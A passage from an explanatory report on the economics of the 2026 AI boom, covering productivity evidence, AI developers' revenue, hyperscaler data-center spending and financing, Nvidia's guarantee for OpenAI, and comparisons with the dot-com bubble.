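One reason individual gains don't show up in company accounts is that companies waste the time their employees save. Rogelberg reports that in a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, 42% said that regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week. Most said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half weren't using it for more strategic work. If 42% of workers turned eight hours of a 40-hour week into extra output, total output would rise by more than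 8%, far more than any rise in the US statistics.

### Much more code, slightly more software

AI should pay off soonest in the software industry, but even there most of the gain does not reach customers. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied several generations of AI coding tools. They found that the tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

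Besides writing code, releasing software involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what breaks. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. With a 180% increase, developers write code 2.8 times as fast, and the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The other 64 hours stay the same, so the release takes 77 hours and the team can produce 30% more releases. On these assumptions, even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could release only 56% more software unless the other work also got faster.

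The download figures are more worrying for anyone expecting AI to raise profits. If developers release 30% more software and users don't want more of it, each release is worth less on average. Downloads are a poor measure of financial gain, though, because a company can save a lot of money with a program that only its own staff use. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. That should eventually raise buyers' margins a little, at the expense of the software companies whose shares did badly in early 2026.

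### The revenue of AI developers

Businesses are paying so much more for AI that many of them probably think they are getting something for their money. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

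The two companies' sales are still small compared with the economy. At the third quarter's pace, they come to $108 billion a year, about a third of one percent of US GDP, and some of that comes from consumers and from abroad. Even if customers got $2 of benefit for every dollar they spent, their net gain would be too small to stand out in national productivity figures, so those figures could stay flat while AI revenue grew quickly.

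Slok argued that much of the money didn't come from businesses that were profiting from AI. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in August he divided the industry into layers and calculated their operating margins. Companies that make chips and equipment had a margin of 41%, while those that make AI models and applications had a margin of -59%. Slok concluded that investors, not customers, were funding the boom's profits.

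This is an overstatement. A margin of -59% means that for every $1 of sales, the model and application companies spent $1.59. Customers therefore covered 63% of the companies' costs, and investors covered the rest. The losses also varied widely between companies. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before.

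But some of those customers were spending investors' money. Slok wrote in October that 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders were backed by venture capital firms (Ma, 2026, *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*). A startup that pays for AI with money it has raised may stop when that money runs out. However, the figure doesn't show what share of all AI spending came from these venture-backed companies. Some large companies also inflated their AI use for a while. Meta and others had encouraged employees to use more AI by ranking them on internal leaderboards, and some employees used it for its own sake.

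Revenue growth slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI in the fall. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI's slowdown is better evidence for Slok's argument, although it may partly be due to customers moving to Anthropic or to cheaper models.

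### What if tokens become almost free?

In his June post Slok also warned that if the cost of tokens headed toward zero for most uses, there wouldn't be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surged. If the price of a token falls by 90%, customers have to use ten times as many for revenue to stay the same.

On October 20 he added that demand for computing was highly sensitive to price. This is hard to reconcile with the June warning, because lower prices increase revenue when demand is that sensitive. If the same 90% cut leads customers to use 15 times as many tokens, revenue rises by half.

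Slok could still be right about profit, because the seller has to pay for the computing behind every extra token. He was closer to this argument in October, when he said the "core economic flaw" in the case for AI stocks was that an extra unit of computing costs more to produce than it is worth to users. If so, more usage adds to the losses. Anthropic is a counterexample, because it made an operating profit in the second quarter. But one profitable quarter at one developer doesn't settle whether the hyperscalers that supply the computing will earn enough on it.

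### Gains may come late

Technologies that many industries can use have often taken years to raise measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labor productivity began accelerating around mid-1996, but the full benefits of the internet took several more years to appear in the data, according to Fortune (2026). Slok's five years looks short compared with that timetable.

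Companies have to pay for a reorganization before they benefit from it. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. Ricoh, a digital services company, used AI to take over administrative work on insurance claims. It spent about $500,000 on consultants and $200,000 a month on AI fees, and at first the work cost three times as much as doing it by hand. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School who led a case study of the project, told Fortune that the division eventually tripled its productivity, but it took "a hell of a long time".

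Whether this was a good investment depends on how much work Ricoh had. The division went from 44 employees to 39, so the fees of $2.4 million a year come to $480,000 for each job eliminated, which is a bad deal. But at triple the productivity, 39 people can do the work of 117. If Ricoh had enough claims to keep them busy and the fees stayed the same, it would be paying about $31,000 a year for each of the 78 additional people it would otherwise have needed. Companies that use AI only to cut staff may see little profit from it until they can also sell more.

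The history of computers makes a delay plausible, but it is weak evidence that AI will follow the same path, because in its first few years a technology that never pays off looks just like one that pays off slowly. Slok left both possibilities open in February, writing "Maybe there is a J-curve effect" and then "Maybe not" in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*.

### Customers may get the benefit

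AI could also be saving businesses a lot of money without raising their margins, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. For example, a company with sales of $1,000 and costs of $900 might spend $30 on AI that saves it $90, reducing its costs to $840.

| Invented company | Before AI | Only this company has AI | Everyone has AI | Only its rivals have AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
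| Sales | $1,000 | $1,000 | $933 | $933 |
| Costs, including AI | $900 | $840 | $840 | $900 |
| Profit | $100 | $160 | $93 | $33 |
| Margin | 10% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| Paid to the AI supplier | $0 | $30 | $30 | $0 |

When every company has AI, they cut prices until their margins are back to 10%. Their customers save $67, and the AI supplier still gets its $30. Companies keep paying because the margin of any that stopped would drop to 4%. The main weakness in Slok's claim that AI valuations depend entirely on higher margins in the S&P 493 is that businesses may have to buy AI just to keep the margins they have.

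Research on nearly half a million sentences from companies' earnings calls found executives very optimistic about AI. After that research, Fortune (2026) also raised the possibility that the benefits of AI will appear as cheaper and more abundant output and never as higher measured productivity.

However, the argument can't explain all of Slok's evidence. Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker in the S&P 493 has been essentially flat since 2019. If the invented company saves its $90 by employing fewer people, its workforce shrinks by at least 10% while its sales fall by less than 7%, so revenue per worker rises by about 4% or more. Large savings on staff should therefore raise this measure even if customers get all the benefit. Small savings, or savings in only a few companies, could still have too little effect on the average to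 notice.

Competition could leave the AI suppliers with little profit too. DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, endorsed the economics writer Noah Smith's comparison of AI suppliers to airlines, which are extremely useful to passengers but make almost no money. Under such competition, the $30 in the table would shrink toward the cost of supplying the AI.

### Slok in October and November

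Slok became blunter as AI stocks fell again in October. In Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, he called the decline "The AI Reset" and described it as investors lowering their expectations of future cash flows. On October 24 he wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He said mainstream companies were starting to treat token spending as a cost that hurts their margins. This partly conflicts with McKinsey's survey, in which most respondents expected their organizations to invest more in AI over the next year.

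Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, disagreed about what would come next. He expected AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy, according to *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman had also found that US industries outside manufacturing tended to have slower employment growth where more firms used AI. This suggests that AI was having an effect outside technology, and companies that hire fewer people should eventually have lower costs. But this is only a correlation, and struggling industries may be quicker to try AI to save money.

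By November Slok sounded more hopeful. He estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). This is consistent with his October notes, because building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever makes money from it. In an interview published on November 23, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff found him "cautiously optimistic", and more optimistic than Kotlikoff himself (Kotlikoff, 2026, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*). Slok still saw no effect of AI on overall US productivity or employment, and said AI would need to deliver major productivity gains to justify the spending. Despite his more hopeful tone, he still held the view he had held since February, that the payoff might come but hadn't yet.

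Slok's employer, Apollo, has money at stake in this argument. It manages roughly $1 trillion, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). It lends to companies, buys stakes in them and invests in infrastructure, and it describes itself on its website as "a key financing partner" for innovative industries. Apollo may gain if investors become nervous about public stock markets and move their money into private loans, but it would lose money if an AI bust left borrowers unable to repay. Because these interests conflict, they are a weak reason to discount his warnings. The figures on margins and productivity also come from outside Apollo, and anyone can check them.

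Kotlikoff and Slok also discussed whether AI could raise productivity dramatically without producing enough profit to justify the investment. Kotlikoff thought this would be bad for US stockholders but great for the country, unless the fall in share prices caused a recession.

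## Could the spending on data centers pay for itself?

The data centers that hyperscalers built in 2025 could probably pay for themselves, because rough figures show cloud revenue growing fast enough by mid-2026 to cover their cost. But spending about doubled in 2026 and was set to rise again in 2027, so revenue has to grow by more each year. Much of that revenue must come from businesses, most of which weren't earning more because of AI. The hyperscalers were also borrowing more to pay for construction.

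### How much are they spending?

Published totals for capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026 range from about $720 billion to $957 billion, partly because they cover different companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' own forecasts. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) gives analysts' estimates for five American companies. The research firm TrendForce also includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

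| Total | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720-740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Apollo | the same four and Oracle | $892 billion | $1.13 trillion |
| TrendForce | the same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

TrendForce's total for 2026 is higher than Apollo's because it includes the Chinese companies. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that the five American companies made up nearly 90% of TrendForce's total in August. At that share, they would account for about $860 billion of the $957 billion for 2026, slightly less than Apollo's figure. For 2027 they would account for about $1.35 trillion, some $200 billion more than Apollo's figure, so TrendForce expects these companies to spend much more that year than Apollo does.

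Apollo's 2026 figure looks too high. It includes about $56 billion for Oracle, which leaves $836 billion for the other four companies. They had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend about $320 billion in the fourth quarter, about 50% more than the record $210 billion they spent in the third. The analysts may be counting leases that the companies leave out.

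In September 2025 analysts expected the five American companies to spend $465 billion in 2026 and $495 billion in 2027, so they thought spending would almost stop growing. By October 2026 they had nearly doubled their forecast for 2026 and more than doubled the one for 2027.

TrendForce forecast $520 billion in capital spending by cloud providers for 2026 in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025). By May, it had raised the forecast to $830 billion in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), partly because it had added ByteDance to the companies it counted. After the July sell-off, it raised the forecast twice in August and once in October.

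A lot of the extra money buys the same memory at a higher price. TrendForce (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that total capex would rise 50%. At those rates, for every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for buildings, processors and everything else besides memory would fall from $53 to $48, or about 9%.

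That forecast is extreme, and Arya's estimate of memory's share was only 35%. But TrendForce's October increase also mostly reflected higher prices, so capex forecasts are a poor guide to how much computing power the companies are adding. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% because servers were more expensive, parts were short and suppliers wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026).

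### Did anyone cut back after July?

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast after July, and only slightly. The table gives the forecasts for 2026 that Fitzgerald collected, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |

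Microsoft trimmed $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because demand had weakened. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. The four companies' capex from July to September was 84% higher than a year earlier. The spending cuts that many investors had feared falling share prices would cause hadn't happened by the end of October.

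### What $100 billion has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers, with $60 billion going to chips and other equipment and $40 billion to buildings, power and cooling. The actual split is similar. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, and Deloitte puts servers at about 60% of the cost of a typical large site.

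This calculation assumes that the equipment lasts six years, the buildings last 25, investors want a return of 10% a year, and running costs are $5 billion a year. Electricity should be a modest part of the running costs. Nvidia says a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so $100 billion buys nearly two gigawatts. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, running two gigawatts all year would cost about $1.2 billion.

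The company has to earn back the price of each asset, plus the return, before the asset wears out. This works like a mortgage payment. For an asset that costs C and lasts n years, at a required return of r, the yearly amount is:

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives $13.8 billion a year for the equipment and $4.4 billion for the buildings. With running costs, the data centers have to bring in $23.2 billion a year. The table shows results for different equipment lifetimes and required returns.

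| Life of chips and equipment | 7% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $31.3 billion | $33.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 4 years | $26.1 billion | $28.3 billion | $32.2 billion |
| 6 years | $21.0 billion | $23.2 billion | $27.0 billion |
| 8 years | $18.5 billion | $20.7 billion | $24.6 billion |

The company needs about 45% more revenue if the chips last three years instead of six, but less than $1 billion more if the buildings last 15 years instead of 25. Whether the spending pays for itself therefore depends mostly on how long the chips can earn money. That may be shorter than the time they keep working, because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. The rent for chips also tends to fall as they age, so the company needs more than $23.2 billion in the early years to make up for lower revenue later.

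### Is revenue growing fast enough?

Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*. Revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 36.7% to $42.2 billion (cappnotes, 2026). Over a full year, increases of that size would add about $45 billion to each business's revenue. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June (Microsoft, 2026). That was an increase of about $29 billion.

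Together that is about $120 billion of new yearly revenue, enough to pay for a little over $500 billion of data centers at $23.2 billion for each $100 billion. TrendForce's figures imply that its nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, so the 2025 data centers look affordable on this measure.

The comparison favors the cloud companies because it leaves out their spending on software, sales and research, and includes some growth that has little to do with AI. Some of the revenue also comes from AI developers that are spending their investors' money.

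The four largest spenders would need about $170 billion of new yearly revenue to pay for their 2026 capital spending. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, they would need about $230 billion a year on top of that.

Amazon, for example, would have to earn about $51 billion a year on its $220 billion of capex in 2026 if all of it went into data centers. Amazon told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Starting from the pace of mid-2026, 40% growth would add about $68 billion in a year, which is enough, but 25% growth would add only $42 billion.

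Meta's spending is harder to justify because the company has no large cloud business and must earn the money back mainly through advertising and its own AI products. For its 2026 capital spending to pay for itself, Meta would need about $32 billion of extra revenue a year, or 13% of its annualized second-quarter sales. Meta says its AI system, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, but it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

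The memory shortage adds another risk. If memory is 47% of the cost of a $100 billion data center and memory prices halve after it is finished, a rival can build the same thing for about $76 billion. The rival can then charge less and still earn its 10%, while the company that built during the shortage can't earn 10% at those lower prices.

### Buildings that last 25 years

Companies spread the cost of a building over its expected life instead of deducting it all from profit in the year they pay for it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. For $100 billion of buildings, it is $6.7 billion a year over 15 years, or $4 billion a year over 25. The company spends the same cash either way. Assuming the longer life makes its profit $2.7 billion a year higher for the first 15 years and $4 billion a year lower for the next ten.

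At the start of July 2026, Microsoft raised the useful life it assumes in its accounts for data-center buildings and offices from 15 to 25 years. It announced no change for the equipment inside them. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* reports that Microsoft's accounts put the life of servers and network equipment at two to six years. The extension in the title dates from 2022.

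Overestimating how long chips last would distort profits much more than making the same mistake with buildings. In the $100 billion example, Microsoft's change would cut the yearly charge for buildings from $2.7 billion to $1.6 billion. The yearly charge for equipment is $10 billion if it lasts six years, but would be $15 billion if it lasted only four.

Twenty-five years also seems reasonable for a building. Alphabet assumes its data centers will last seven to 40 years. James Ooi, a market strategist at Tiger Brokers, told Subhani that the land, buildings, power and cooling can support several generations of chips.

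The change had a bigger effect on Microsoft's reported capex, which includes finance leases, which resemble buying the building with a loan, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life is normally a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many of Microsoft's future leases will now count as operating leases.

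As a result, Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 dropped from $190 billion to $175 billion without any change in its plans, Fortune (2026) reports. The lower figure did not reflect a cut in AI spending.

### Why Amazon rose and Alphabet fell

The four largest spenders published their results between July 22 and July 30, during the worst of the sell-off.

| Company | Result | Forecast for 2026 capex | Shares afterward |
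|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (July 22) | cloud revenue up 82% | raised by $15 billion | nearly -7% |
| Meta (July 29) | profit per share $6.18, against $7.22 expected | low end raised by $5 billion | -7.5% |
| Microsoft (July 29) | Azure revenue up 43% | plans unchanged | +15.5% |
| Amazon (July 30) | AWS revenue up 36.7% | raised by $20 billion | +15.3% |

Amazon raised its spending forecast by more than Alphabet did, so investors weren't simply punishing companies for spending. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* attributes the difference in investors' reactions to whether AI investments were making money. That explanation fits Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Meta, which missed profit forecasts and, according to XTB's *Chalk and Cheese* (2026), gave a weak revenue forecast. But it doesn't fit Alphabet, whose cloud business grew the fastest and more than tripled its operating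 profit in a year, to $8.8 billion.

Free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its business after paying for capex, better explains investors' reaction to Alphabet. Alphabet's was negative for the first time in its history, at -$5.9 billion. Meta's fell 91%. Microsoft still had $19.6 billion and expected to stay positive for the whole fiscal year. Alphabet's capex forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion was also a shock, because analysts had expected $187.1 billion, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026).

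Alphabet's shares also had further to fall than Microsoft's, which were already well down for the year. Gil Luria, head of technology research at D.A. Davidson, said in *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026) that investors had priced Alphabet at nearly $400 a share "as if it was the only winner". He thought the market was overreacting and that about $320 was much more reasonable.

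The timing of the earnings reports probably also affected how the shares moved. Alphabet reported while funds were still being forced to sell, and Microsoft and Amazon reported as Situational Awareness was handing its shares to Citadel. On July 31 Alphabet's shares rose 7.1% without any new results of its own, recovering most of their earlier loss. One-day share moves in these conditions are weak evidence of what investors thought of a company's spending.

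Net profit was a poor guide to the return on data centers that quarter because investment gains inflated it. Alphabet reported $112 billion, the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, but 69% of it came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Amazon's profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its investments, according to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026). Its operating profit, which excludes such gains, was $27.5 billion, up 43%.

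By October, free cash flow had turned negative at Amazon and Meta too. The four companies together generated $62 billion in free cash flow over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

Companies that spend more than they earn have to use their savings or borrow. Subhani reports that by August companies had raised roughly $450 billion to $490 billion in bonds and loans for AI. Alphabet had recently borrowed $100 billion even though it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc*.

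Much larger sums don't appear as debt in the accounts. Subhani puts off-balance-sheet debt and future lease commitments at the large technology companies at about $1.65 trillion. These obligations take several forms:

- Leases that haven't started. Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of them, according to BTW Media, up from the $92.7 billion that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. It starts paying when it gets the use of the buildings.
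- Purchase commitments. Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of computing capacity, inventory, energy and other things by the end of September.
- Joint ventures. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It puts in about $8 billion, other investors supply the rest, and Meta then leases the finished buildings.
- Guarantees. Alphabet had about $51 billion of commitments to back other companies' data centers.

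A company that will need the capacity anyway is only agreeing to pay for it later, so these commitments aren't necessarily reckless. The danger is that they last longer than the demand. Microsoft's customers had signed contracts worth $678 billion that ran for an average of 2.3 years, while some of its data-center leases run for up to 20 years.

An analyst asked Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, what would happen if the industry had built too much. She said that Microsoft could slow down if demand changed, because most of the cost was in processors, which it could order late. It could also delay construction. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. Hood's answer works for chips that Microsoft hasn't ordered yet, but not for those it already owns, and Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments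 suggests that not every hyperscaler has kept as much flexibility.

Lenders became more nervous in October. Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, which pays out if the company defaults. On October 22, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt cost a record of about $115,000 a year, based on prices in Ma. For CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, it cost over $1.1 million. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, those prices imply yearly default risks of about 2% for Meta and 19% for CoreWeave. The true risks are probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want a profit. Still, lenders considered Meta a fairly safe borrower and CoreWeave a dangerous one.

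### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

Circular financing means a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. The example that worried investors most in July was a plan for Nvidia to back a huge OpenAI data center in southern Ohio.

In June OpenAI was in talks to lease a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio that would cost at least $500 billion to build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026). On July 26 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion of the financing. OpenAI lacks the credit rating that lenders normally demand for such loans, so Nvidia would promise to cover obligations that OpenAI or the project couldn't meet, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing*. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 4.5% during trading the next day.

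This guarantee can't be $750 billion, because that is more than the whole campus would cost. Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion to $600 billion.

The deal the companies signed on August 17 was much smaller. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia capped its guarantee at $105 billion. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover certain lease and power payments and losses in the value of parts of the site. This helps the developer, SB Energy, borrow. OpenAI will lease the campus for up to 20 years, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier in the initial phase. The plan had shrunk to up to eight gigawatts, of which only 0.8 should be ready in 2028.

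A guarantee like this can be good business. Suppose a chipmaker sells a customer $100 of chips that cost $40 to make, and guarantees $100 of the customer's payments to get the sale. If there is a 20% chance of default and a default would cost the chipmaker $50, the guarantee costs $10 on average, while the sale earns $60. Morningstar's *Nvidia* similarly argued that such guarantees would let Nvidia sell more equipment and encourage people to use more AI. Nvidia can also afford a large loss, since the full $105 billion is about 2% of what the company was worth in July.

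But an average doesn't show when the losses would come. OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI collapses, and then Nvidia's other customers would stop buying too. A chipmaker with ten of these guarantees could owe $500 just as its sales disappeared. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes the same worry on a larger scale, that so many deals among the same few companies could put the financial system at risk.

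Critics also say that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. If OpenAI can afford the chips only because Nvidia guarantees its payments, the sale is weak evidence of what AI users will pay. Luria disliked the guarantees and said "this ecosystem is propping itself up", but he wouldn't call the boom circular. By his count, consumers and businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $120 billion a year, up from nothing two years earlier, and that money came from outside the ecosystem.

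Microsoft's accounts support both sides of this argument. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than the leading AI developers, so its current sales are mostly not circular. Its future sales depend more on OpenAI. The value of its signed contracts grew 84% in a year, but only 25% excluding OpenAI.

Nvidia has also been looking for others to take on the risk. In August it joined six large financial institutions in setting up platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. In July, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had concluded that sponsors of certain data-center debt didn't have to keep a share of the risk. Nvidia would lose less if those projects failed, but sponsors with none of their own money at stake have less reason to check whether a data center can pay for itself.

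## Was this like the dot-com bubble?

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI had a well-known precedent. In the late 1990s Lucent and other telecom equipment makers lent customers billions of dollars to buy their equipment, and lost much of the money when those customers went bankrupt. By July 2026 people constantly compared AI with the internet boom, sometimes with good reason. US shares cost nearly as much relative to their past ten years of profits as they had in 2000, and AI investment was a larger part of the economy than telecom investment had been. But the leading companies of 2026 were extremely profitable, and the memory shares that collapsed in July had looked cheap relative to their profits. Earlier memory-chip cycles are a closer match for those shares.

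### A warning three years too early

On December 5, 1996, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", as quoted in Net Interest's *Bubble Trouble*. Investors took this as a warning, though he hadn't said that shares were in a bubble. The Nasdaq Composite was at about 1,300 at the time.

Over the next three years investors bought almost anything connected with the internet. Many of the companies had no profits or even revenue, and adding ".com" to a name was often enough to lift the share price, according to Thierry Roncalli's *The AI boom isn't the dot-com bubble*. The Nasdaq peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. By October 9, 2002, it had fallen 78% to 1,114.11, and it didn't set a new record until 2015.

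Greenspan was right about prices, but his warning was useless for timing. The index nearly quadrupled after his speech, so a $100 bet against it that day would have been down about $288 at the peak. When the index later hit bottom, it was 14% lower than when he spoke. More recent warnings have been no better on timing. The European Central Bank began warning about expensive shares in 2014 (The Irish Times, *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014*, 2026), and the S&P 500 has more than tripled since then.

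The dot-com crash was long and uneven. The Nasdaq lost 34% in the first five weeks, compared with about 10% in the eight weeks to July 29, 2026. The Nasdaq then rose by about a third between late May and the start of September 2000, but ended that year 51% below its peak. Utilities and consumer staples both rose more than 40% that year, according to *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026). A rotation like the one that reassured some investors in July 2026 therefore also happened while the dot-com bubble was bursting.

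### Who made the comparison, and what they meant

Some people based the comparison on prices. Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, strategists at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, wrote in a market update that the US stock market was "clearly in bubble territory" (quoted on July 14 in the blog post *Portents Of Doom*, 2026). They thought the bubble might be worse than the one in 2000, because profits were also far above their long-term trend and could fall back.

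Others worried about the spending. According to 金融界, Tom Essaye, founder of Sevens Report Research, argued in June that companies in 2000 had been right to expect more internet users but wrong to expect huge profits from them soon. He said that if Google canceled ten data centers because they were unprofitable, Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Sandisk would all lose orders. He did not predict that this was about to happen. *Portents Of Doom* describes a draft report by career staff at the US Treasury, who compared parts of the AI market to the dot-com bubble and found AI companies more deeply entrenched in the economy than the internet companies had been.

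Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI said in the spring that the market "feels like 1999" because relatives, doctors and Uber drivers were all talking about AI shares, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Bank of America found that the gap between the best and worst technology shares in the S&P 500 was the widest since February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq's peak, investingLive (2026) reports. But a wide gap can have an ordinary cause. In 2026, a shortage of memory chips was making some technology companies rich while AI threatened the business of others.

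On June 9, hedge fund investor Gavin Baker rejected the comparison, calling the AI boom "a roller coaster that's kind of a gentle sine wave" next to 1999 (Richmond, 2026, *Hedge Fund Investor Says Today's AI Boom Is 'Nothing' Compared to 1999*). His phrase fairly described the Nasdaq that summer, but not memory shares.

Roncalli, who works for the fund manager Amundi, also rejected the dot-com parallel. He thought the main danger was that the market had come to depend on a few companies. Dan Niles, a fund manager and former chip analyst, accepted the parallel but thought AI was at the equivalent of 1997, with years of construction still to come. His view would lead an investor to buy, while Emanuel's comparison with the same boom would probably lead one to sell.

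According to Fortune, the research firm Capital Economics said in late June that the bubble was close to bursting, but that real profits had sustained it, unlike the dot-com bubble. Redwheel, a fund manager, said that unsustainable valuations ended the dot-com boom, whereas the AI boom's weak point was improbable profit forecasts.

### 2000 and 2026 side by side

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides a share price by the average inflation-adjusted profit per share of the previous ten years. The table also gives the forward ratio and other measures. The table's concentration figures come from *AI Boom or Bubble?* (Defend, Lepetit and Roncalli, 2026), which compares AI shares with the technology, media and telecom shares of the 1990s.

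| Measure | Dot-com boom | AI boom | Source | Does it suggest another dot-com bubble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio, US technology | 58 (2000 peak) | about 25 (May 2026) | Fortune | No |
| CAPE, S&P 500 | 44.2 (2000) | 41.0 (mid-2026) | *Portents Of Doom* | Yes |
| S&P 500 profits | under 1 standard deviation above trend (2000) | 1.8 above trend (mid-2026) | *Portents Of Doom* | No, if the profits last |
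| Boom shares' part of the S&P 500 | 44.8%, in 96 companies (February 2000) | 38.2%, in 44 companies (September 2025) | Defend and colleagues | Yes |
| New listings | many companies without profits or revenue | a few giants, with SpaceX at over 100 times revenue (June 2026) | Roncalli; Tully | Partly |
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 1.1% (telecom and fiber, 1996–2003) | 1.9% (2022–2029, partly forecast) | Slok and colleagues (October 2026) | Yes |
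| Debt | heavy borrowing by telecom companies | AI nearly half of investment-grade bond sales (mid-2026) | *Portents Of Doom* | Partly, as the biggest borrowers are stronger |

Stocks look more expensive on the CAPE than on the forward ratio because profits have grown so fast. Suppose a company earned $10 a share for nine years and $30 in the tenth, and analysts expect $40 next year. At a price of $800, its forward ratio is 20, which looks ordinary. Its profit averaged $12 a share over the ten years, so its CAPE is 67, higher than the US market's has ever been. Which ratio is the better guide depends on whether the company can keep earning about $40 a share.

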